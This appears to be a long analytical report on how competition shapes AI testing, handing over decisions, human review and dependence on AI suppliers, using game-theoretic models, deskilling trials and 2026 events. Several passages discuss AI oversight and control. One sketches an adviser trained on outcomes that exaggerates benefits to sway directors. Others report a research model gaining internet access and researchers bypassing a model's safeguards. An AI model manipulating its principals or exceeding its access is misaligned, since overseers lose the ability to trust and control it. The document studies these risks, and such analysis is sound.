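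The researchers describe several ways the scheme could fail. The market is useful only if it affects the outside world, but harm could escape through every connection to that world. Agents could produce more requests than human reviewers can properly check. Safer agents might cost more to run and lose business to careless ones. Enforcing the rules also takes some central infrastructure, which powerful people or the network of agents itself might capture. Whoever controlled it could switch off every agent's safeguards at once, or use those safeguards as weapons.

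## Whether competition forces fast deployment and the handover of decisions

A hospital that tests every new AI service for six months, and then has a doctor confirm every treatment the service recommends, may lose patients to a rival that does neither. Testing delays the service's introduction, and the doctor's approval slows every decision after that. Competition can weaken one precaution without weakening the other. A hospital might rush a service into use but keep doctors in charge of treatment, or test it for years and then let it choose treatments alone.

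### Why two firms would both skip testing

Suppose firms A and B sell rival services for assessing benefit claims, and each has a new version ready. Each firm can test its new version first or deploy it at once. The table gives invented profits in millions, with A's profit listed first.

| | B tests | B deploys untested |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| A deploys untested | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

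Suppose two competing developers, A and B, each choose whether to test an AI service before deploying it. If B tests, A earns 8 by deploying at once and 5 by testing. If B deploys at once, A earns 3 by doing the same and 1 by testing. Whatever B does, A earns more by deploying at once, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore deploy without testing and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had tested.

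A penalty of 4 for untested deployment reverses the choice, making testing better for each firm whatever its rival does. If B tests, A earns 8 − 4 = 4 by deploying at once, which is less than the 5 it earns by testing. If B deploys at once, A earns 3 − 4 = −1 by doing the same, which is less than the 1 it earns by testing.

The penalty could come from a regulator, from lawsuits or from customers who leave after a failure, but it has to be likely as well as large. Both firms are certain to test only if the expected penalty is more than 3, the gap between 8 and 5. A penalty of 4 is too small if a firm expects to escape it more than a quarter of the time. With an expected penalty of 2.5, a firm would earn 5.5 by deploying untested while its rival tested, but only 0.5 if both deployed untested. Each firm would want to do the opposite of the other, so one untested service would probably reach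 the market.

Firms that release a new version every few months face this choice repeatedly. If A skips testing once, it gains 3, but B may then stop testing too, which lowers A's payoff by 2 in every later round. After two of those rounds, A has lost more than it gained. Fear of this could keep both firms testing even without a penalty for skipping tests, if each can see what the other does and neither expects the contest to end soon.

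Drexler also expected better AI to offset some of the temptation to accept risks, because it would speed up testing along with the rest of development. If tests took a day instead of six months, a firm that skipped them would gain only a day's lead, and the 8 in the table would fall towards 5.

### A race to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a harsher contest, a single race to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has five ingredients:

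- There are *n* teams.
- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than willingness to take risks.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- The teams share a level of enmity *e*, from 0 if they do not mind who succeeds to 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.
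- The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added a risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the cost:

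*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that fraction is more than 1. With *µ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams would choose a safety of one half, and five teams would choose one fifth. The chance of disaster would be 50% in the first race and 80% in the second.

When *µ* = 2, the widest possible gap in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. The formulas for all three states of knowledge then give the following chances of disaster.

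| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always raises the danger, and adding teams usually does. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but it sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A team that did not know it had a close rival would have less reason to take that risk.

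However, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team is less likely to beat many competitors. If skill and enmity both matter little, it can also be safer for each team to know every team's capability than to know only its own.

The teams accept a high risk of disaster even though a disaster would be as bad for the winner as for anyone else. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies will control their AI properly because failures would cost them money. That deterrent works in an ordinary market, but it may be too weak in a race where losing is nearly as bad as a disaster.

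### How far the model fits services

The model assumes a single race with one finishing line. In a world of services, the second-best translation company can still sell translations and may catch up next year, so a rival's success does much less harm and the enmity *e* should be low. However, Robin Hanson expected such a world to have many suppliers, which means a high number of firms *n*. When firms know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', *e* and *n* affect safety only through their product, so halving the enmity while doubling the number of firms would leave the danger unchanged.

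Recursive improvement could also make a market for services more like the race. If the leading company's AI speeds up its own research enough, a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up, and losing would again have severe consequences.

Armstrong and colleagues considered knowledge of capability, but not knowledge of safety. Each of the two firms selling benefits services needed to know whether the other had tested in order to respond to its behaviour. In practice, it is difficult to reveal information about safety and capability separately. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove information that could speed up other developers. In the race model, such secrecy makes everyone safer. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes it harder for rivals to trust one another,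 and trust is one of their main remedies. They also suggest joint projects and mergers between teams.

### Signs of pressure to move fast

Google has faced this pressure for years. It declared a "code red" in late 2022, when OpenAI's ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google DeepMind was having trouble releasing models in an increasingly competitive market. An engineer there said that when something underperforms, Google usually responds with a huge reorganisation and moves computing power and priorities elsewhere.

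By November, Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the work, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The launches are good evidence of pressure to release quickly, but they do not show that Google tested any of the models less.

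Companies that buy AI are also rushing to use it. The online shop platform Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. In a 2026 survey, more than 70% of software developers said they used AI every day. At Google, AI wrote 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Software is a poor guide to the rest of the economy, because developers can usually test a program immediately and undo a bad change, while a hospital cannot do that with a treatment.

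### Fast decisions and important ones

In his 2019 report, Drexler argued that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He accepted that competition would push them to hand over tactical ones, where speed decides the outcome. No person can guide a defensive missile or trade shares as quickly as a computer, so an army or a bank that kept humans in control of these tasks might lose. When a country chooses which weapons to develop, the quality of the decision matters much more than its speed, because the choice guides years of work.

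Leaders could use AI for strategy without giving up authority. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest several excellent options, and a leader who is short of time can pick one by instinct. A strategy developed slowly can also include rapid responses. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. Drexler thought that handing higher-level decisions to AI would bring greater risks and smaller benefits, so he expected senior leaders to keep their authority unless somebody more powerful removed them.

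The nuclear example also shows a weakness in approving responses years in advance. The leader keeps formal authority over the response but may have no time to reconsider it when a crisis occurs.

As services get faster, more of the decisions Drexler considered strategic will also come under the kind of pressure he expected only in tactics. If a review takes time *r* and the work it approves takes time *w*, the review accounts for *r*/(*r* + *w*) of the total time. For a one-day review of a year-long research programme, that share is about 0.3%. If AI services complete the same programme in ten days, the share rises to 9%, and for a job that lasts an hour it would be 96%. Drexler argued that human work becomes the main source of delay once machines have sped up everything else.

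### The chief executive who cannot improve on the advice

Ngo's objection in *Comments on CAIS* does not depend on speed. He imagined a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI and has another carry it out. Once she can no longer improve on either, the company has no reason to keep her. The company would then merge its narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and might give that system a goal without limits, such as "maximise shareholder value". By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. The two disagreed about how strongly competition pushes companies to do this.

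Shah did not expect companies with human leaders to fall far behind, because the AI adviser would do most of the thinking and a person would only have to check that the result made sense, perhaps with help from other services. Ngo replied that the AI would then be running the company, with a human ready to stop it. The AI would act as a present-day chief executive does, and the humans would act as a board of directors. Shah answered that people have considerable control over today's chief executives, at least compared with the control they fear they would have over a superintelligence.

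Ngo was less reassured by the comparison. Chief executives come closer than most people to maximising a single measure, and they can do almost anything to raise it, such as entering new countries or influencing politics. Nearly all their work is thinking, so advising them well is about as hard as doing the job.

A board can control a chief executive partly because it has other sources of information and other candidates for the post. It would lose much of that control if it learned about the company only from the AI running the company. In AI Prospects, Drexler later proposed keeping planning, choice, execution and review separate, as organisations already do. This can work without anyone controlling what the people or AI systems involved think or want, but only as long as the reviewers can form an independent opinion.

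Ngo's argument is strongest where everyone agrees on the measure of success. If shareholders care only about profit and the AI is better at making it, they have no reason to pay a human chief executive. The argument is weaker for a hospital whose directors have to choose between treating more patients and giving each one more time. Their job is to decide which result the hospital should aim for, and they can do that even if the AI is better at predicting the results. Drexler relies on this point when he says that strategic choices often involve ambiguous criteria.

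### Honest options

A leader who chooses from an AI adviser's list of options has real authority only if the adviser presents those options honestly. Drexler distinguished two ways to train such an adviser. One rewards it for the actual results, which gives it an incentive to get people to take its advice. The other rewards it for the results its advice would have if people took it, so it gains nothing by persuading them.

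Suppose an adviser can recommend one of two plans to the hospital's directors. The better plan is worth 10 but sounds dull, so the directors would accept it half the time. The other is worth 8 and sounds exciting, so they would accept it 90% of the time.

| | Dull plan | Exciting plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of recommending it | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| Result if the directors accept it | 10 | 8 |

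An adviser trained on overall results, which depend on whether its plan is accepted, would recommend the exciting plan and get better results by exaggerating the benefits. If it were trained only on how well a plan works once accepted, it would recommend the dull plan and describe its drawbacks accurately.

Drexler admitted that if developers succeed by selling advice that customers like, competition may favour the most seductive AI adviser, much as a false news story can attract more readers than a true one. Directors could then keep all their formal powers while an AI service in effect made their decisions.

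### Oversight outside the research loop

AI research is where people might seem to have most to gain by removing human supervisors, since each improvement speeds up the next. Drexler argued that a company could do this without losing the oversight that safety requires. He separated three human roles:

- **Participation** means doing some of the research. The process has to wait for people to finish their part.
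- **Guidance** means setting objectives and judging results, which people can do while the research continues.
- **Monitoring** means watching how information flows, where resources go and what new systems can do, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous.

Human participation is the only one of the three roles inside the loop in which one improvement leads to the next, so it is the only one that has to slow the loop down. A company could automate all participation and still keep people in the other two roles. Drexler limited this argument to basic technology, such as algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the outside world until somebody builds a product with it. He thought many products would still need extensive human involvement during development.

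Google DeepMind has begun to let AI agents control part of its computing power, decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model and carry them out, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*. The lab has not said how much computing power the agents control. Their reasoning stays visible to people, and Kavukcuoglu says that full recursive self-improvement is still far away. Letting agents choose experiments gives them real decisions to make, which goes well beyond automated coding, but people can still set the aims and watch the work.

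Figures DeepMind released in October 2026 suggest that people still took part in most of its software work. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI made 91.3% of the lab's code changes in September, but only 11.9% of the requests to add changes to its code were fully autonomous. The other 88.1% needed people to choose a direction, correct the AI or rewrite important parts.

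That 88.1% covers very different amounts of human work. DeepMind counted a request as autonomous if a person gave instructions fewer than three times, so three short corrections put a change in the other group. We also can't tell from the figure why people were involved. If they stepped in because the AI would otherwise have failed, they will step in less as it improves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise finds that agents speed up the company's research but perform unevenly. DeepMind's figure is good evidence that a leading lab had not yet handed over its engineering, but it is weak evidence that the lab would choose not to once it could.

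### When a company ordered twice the output

Guidance and monitoring may not slow a machine down, but they still take human time, and a faster process gives people more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to such checks at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

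The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The order had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase came from changes that affected everybody at once, possibly including better AI models.

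| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Near the end of the period, the company began to accept some changes after AI review alone.

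The officer had ordered more output without asking anyone to give up human review, but people lost much of that role because there was too much to read. Drexler's argument covers the case where a human decision takes too long, but people can also keep the right to decide and stop exercising it.

Code quality did not drop sharply. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to make a repair than to add a new feature. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company may have dropped reviews that were not worth the time, or it may have created problems that will appear later. The company was also a favourable case for AI, because it did not limit spending on the tools and much of its code was new.

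Code review is a low-level decision, so the study does not test whether leaders will hand over strategic decisions. It also concerns a target set by managers, which may not have been a response to competition. Other software organisations have made opposite choices about code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction to AI agents at the software company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The security organisation OWASP and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, require human review of every change. Google says that its developers still review the code AI writes. Competition has so far not led them all to the same policy, though OWASP and Debian do not have to earn profits.

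### What AI leaders say about ceding decisions

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

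Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is close to Drexler's. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions every second, and nobody could approve each one, but people still decide where cars may drive and who is liable for a crash. Many decisions fall between these two kinds, such as which patients a hospital treats first. Public statements are also weak evidence of what companies will do, particularly when rivals make them about one another. None of the leaders in the dispute had to choose between keeping human control and losing customers.

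### Companies that slowed down

OpenAI has shown that a leading company can pause some of its work. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since begun training its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

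These pauses count against the claim that competition makes any delay impossible. They also support Drexler's argument about monitoring, because a system that can halt a job causes little delay while nothing is wrong. But the September pause lasted only 11 days, and the company already knew of a danger from an earlier incident. In the example of the two firms, such an incident works like a penalty because it raises the expected loss from carrying on. A company would find it much harder to stop for a year before anything had gone wrong, while its rivals continued.

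Some people inside the industry doubt that companies can slow down enough by themselves. AI staff have issued a statement asking the US government to help pace development. Huxiu reports that Amodei has asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a breakthrough model before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic could adopt such a delay without a law, but if it waited alone, it would be in the position of the firm that tests while its rival deploys, whereas a law would make the other companies wait too.

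## How hard it has proved to do without AI services

An organisation that wants to stop using an AI service needs either people who can still do the work or another supplier. A whole sector could lose both options if everyone in it relied on the same few suppliers and nobody trained people to do the work. Evidence comes from studies of people's skills after AI help is removed, and from a 2026 government order that made a leading model unavailable.

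### Doctors who went back to working unaided

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days.

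In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% for patients they examined without AI. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the system, so something else may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another explanation. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a change of almost half in either direction.

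A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
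|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it arrived. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with any change between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. A fall as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but it is only just outside that range.

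The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced ones did gain from it, which makes them a better test of dependence, but they were still learning during the study, and this could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though they compared only six doctors, using existing records.

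A hospital might accept some loss of unaided skill if the AI is nearly always available. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure and their own 6-point loss were both right, and the AI were on for a share *a* of examinations, detection would change overall by

8.1*a* − 6.0(1 − *a*) points,

which is a gain whenever *a* is more than about 43%. But the 8.1 points are uncertain too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points to a randomised trial in ordinary practice that found no benefit from this kind of AI at all. A hospital that got no benefit would have nothing to set against the lost skill.

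### Learning with help that later disappears

The Polish and Norwegian doctors had mostly learned their skill before they used AI, but several randomised trials have studied people who were still learning. In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school pupils practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. The pupils with access did 48% better during practice and 17% worse in a later exam without AI, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). That paper's own data cover millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over almost three years. They link generative AI to shorter study time and less knowledge of mathematics, but the pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI.

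*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that Bastani and colleagues also tested a tutor designed to support learning, which largely prevented the harm. Because the trial randomly assigned pupils to different kinds of help, it is good evidence that the form of help makes a difference. It covers only one school subject and provides little evidence about adults at work.

Shen and Tamkin, who worked with Anthropic, ran a similar trial in 2026 with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that those who could use AI understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also did not finish significantly faster. The harm was greatest among those who used the AI passively. The trial was too small to measure the size of the effect precisely, and it tested a skill the programmers were learning,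 not one they already had.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. It consisted of three online experiments, two on fractions and one on reading, with 1,222 people, and produced an effect within 15 minutes. In the fraction experiments, one group could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning for the last three problems.

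In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people who had lost the AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% of those who had never had it. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. In a second experiment, they used a test without AI at the start instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%). The table divides the people in the second experiment by how they said they had used the AI.

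| Group | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Asked the AI for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so the differences between the last three groups may partly reflect who was in them. Those who ignored the AI did better than those who never had it, although both groups solved the problems alone. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the groups had similar scores on the three easy opening problems. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The experiment is strong evidence that people do worse immediately after losing AI help, but they may have had less practice or stopped trying, and both are easy to reverse.

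People's performance with AI can also overstate what they could do without it. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles correctly per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The AI users did worse alone than their results with help had suggested. A benefits office that judged its caseworkers by their work with AI could similarly overestimate its capacity to work without it.

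The loss of skill can be reduced. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), using AI less was not enough, but learners who received feedback on what their recent use of AI meant for their own practice then scored close to people who had never had AI.

For single tasks, the evidence points to a modest loss of skill that depends on how people use the AI. The loss is most consistent among learners who let the AI do the thinking. The Polish and Norwegian studies of experienced workers had conflicting results. None of these trials covered people who had left a task entirely to AI for years, as the caseworkers in the benefits example had, or measured how long it would take to retrain them.

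### Fewer people learning to program

A profession can also lose skills because fewer people enter it. Business Standard reported in October 2026, using National Student Clearinghouse data, that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American universities fell by more than 12% that autumn. Over two years, enrolment in the subject fell by 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students were choosing other subjects.

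Enrolment seems to be falling faster. If it fell by 12% in the second year and 18% over both years, it fell by about 7% in the first (0.82 / 0.88 ≈ 0.93). Students may be avoiding a job they expect machines to take over, as Kulveit and colleagues warned.

Enrolment figures do not record why students chose another subject, though press reports blame the fall in computer science on AI and the disappearance of entry-level programming jobs. Computer science was among the fastest-growing fields until recently, so part of the fall may be a correction after a boom. Students also respond to layoffs and hiring freezes with causes other than AI, and graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, whose numbers change with visa rules. A comparison with countries or subjects where students expected AI to have less effect would be better evidence.

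Even a fall in student numbers caused entirely by AI would not show that the country was losing its ability to write software. Most of today's programmers will work for decades, and some people learn to program without a degree. The danger comes later, when the people who learned the work before AI begin to retire. Universities could expand again before then if students returned, but they would need teachers who still knew the subject and several years to produce graduates.

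*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that current methods cannot determine whether AI is eroding skill formation across a population. AI providers can see which tasks people give AI but not what those people could do without it. Trials measure unaided ability, but only in small groups. Fan proposes linking the two kinds of data by testing people who agree to share their records of AI use.

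### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and called it the most powerful model it had made generally available. It also released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, neither model was available.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, whether or not they were in the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the two models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

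The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the company's own Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter to block the technique. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

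The withdrawal affected far more people than Anthropic's direct customers. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot all lost Fable 5 at once, and work in progress began to fail, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). Buying the model through two clouds therefore gave a company no protection. Developers who had been testing Fable 5 for their products went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to earlier Claude models, The Next Web reports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies with the models built into their own tools might also need controls to keep foreign staff and automated systems from using them.

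The best measurement of the withdrawal's effect comes from a study of programmers. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 GitHub developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, and counted how many of their pull requests were merged within seven days.

| Period | Share of the group's pull requests that named Fable 5 |
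|---|---|
| First three days | 82.3% |
| During the suspension | 0.9% |
| 2–15 July, after its return | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of their pull requests named Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on a standard programming test, compared with 80% for Fable 5. Using the weaker model made almost no difference to the work that Hua could observe. The share of pull requests accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, though the true difference could be anywhere from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The developers did not slow down either. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after its return.

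The suspension makes a good natural experiment because the government, not the developers, chose the dates. The outcome measure, pull request acceptance, is weaker. The group's acceptance rate was already 92.7% before Fable 5 appeared, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, 95% were accepted by the same developer who submitted them, so acceptance mostly shows that a developer considered the work finished. Hua also studied only public projects.

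The case is even weaker as a test of dependence, because three days is too short to build a business around a model, and the developers replaced it with another good model from the same company. It does show that users could switch to the next model down at short notice without a visible loss. A suspension of every Claude model after a year of heavy use would be a much harder test.

The group did not move most of its work back to Fable 5 after the suspension, but this was not entirely a free choice. Anthropic limited Fable 5 to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance and planned to charge extra for it later. The new filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and these then went to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints about both changes.

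Some customers used the interruption to try other suppliers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracks traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models from different companies. The table shows each supplier's share of the text customers sent.

| Supplier | 9–15 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% |
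| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Zhipu | 0% | 6.7% |

Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5% while the total grew. The article concludes that Zhipu, a Chinese company, took most of Anthropic's lost share. But Zhipu released a new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June at a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would probably have gained customers anyway. The article's daily figures for an older Zhipu model come to about 2% of the traffic, so Zhipu's starting share was also higher than the table suggests. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service that makes switching easy.

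### When users wanted an old model back

People can resist losing a service even when the replacement is more capable. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a companion. Within days, OpenAI let paying customers choose GPT-4o again. It permanently withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

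OpenAI quickly restored the old model because it wanted to keep these users as customers. But the decision remained OpenAI's, and six months later it withdrew the model again. The 0.1% figure also understates how many people wanted to keep the model, because free users could not choose it and paying users had to select it themselves. The episode suggests that attachment can make a service hard to give up, which trials of skill would not detect. Nobody needed GPT-4o to do a task, and a companion that a user misses is harder to replace with a rival's product than a coding assistant is.

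### How easily customers can change supplier

A few companies receive most of what businesses spend on language models. In late 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of this spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares:

40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770,

plus a little for the smaller suppliers. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. On OpenRouter, the same sum for the last week of June 2026 is only about 1,400. The comparison is rough, because OpenRouter's figures count text and cheap models process a lot of it for little money. It still suggests that customers spread their work more widely where changing models takes little effort.

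Even in a concentrated market, a leader can lose share quickly. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share was 50% in 2023 and fell by almost half in two years. But some of that drop came from new customers choosing other suppliers. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% of customers had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. The survey does not show whether customers stayed because leaving was expensive or because they were satisfied.

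Rival suppliers also depend on some of the same companies. The chipmaker Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua. A shortage of its chips would affect many AI developers at once. Some have begun to use other chips. TechNode reported in December that chips from the Chinese company Huawei already handle a substantial share of the live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models.

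Open-weight models offer the surest way to leave a supplier, because a customer who has downloaded one can keep using it whatever its developer or a government later decides. The best of them are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. Sebastian Raschka wrote in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis on 3 December 2026. The gap can be much smaller on some kinds of work. When GLM-5.2 appeared in June, less than three weeks after Opus 4.8, it ranked behind only that model on three tests of programming tasks that take several hours, according to *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*.

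How much a gap of some months matters depends on the job. If a closed model from last spring did the work well enough, an open model of similar ability will do it now. Hua's results suggest that even a lead of 11 points on a test may not matter for everyday programming, but the gap does matter on harder work. The Rundown AI reported in December that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own programming test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. A company that moved to Ergo would pay a tenth as much, but the model would fail more than twice as often.

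The customer also has to run the model somewhere. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each. A hospital would need at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to store them, and processing text takes more memory. Most hospitals would rent the computers from a cloud company and so exchange one supplier for another, though they could move the same model between clouds.

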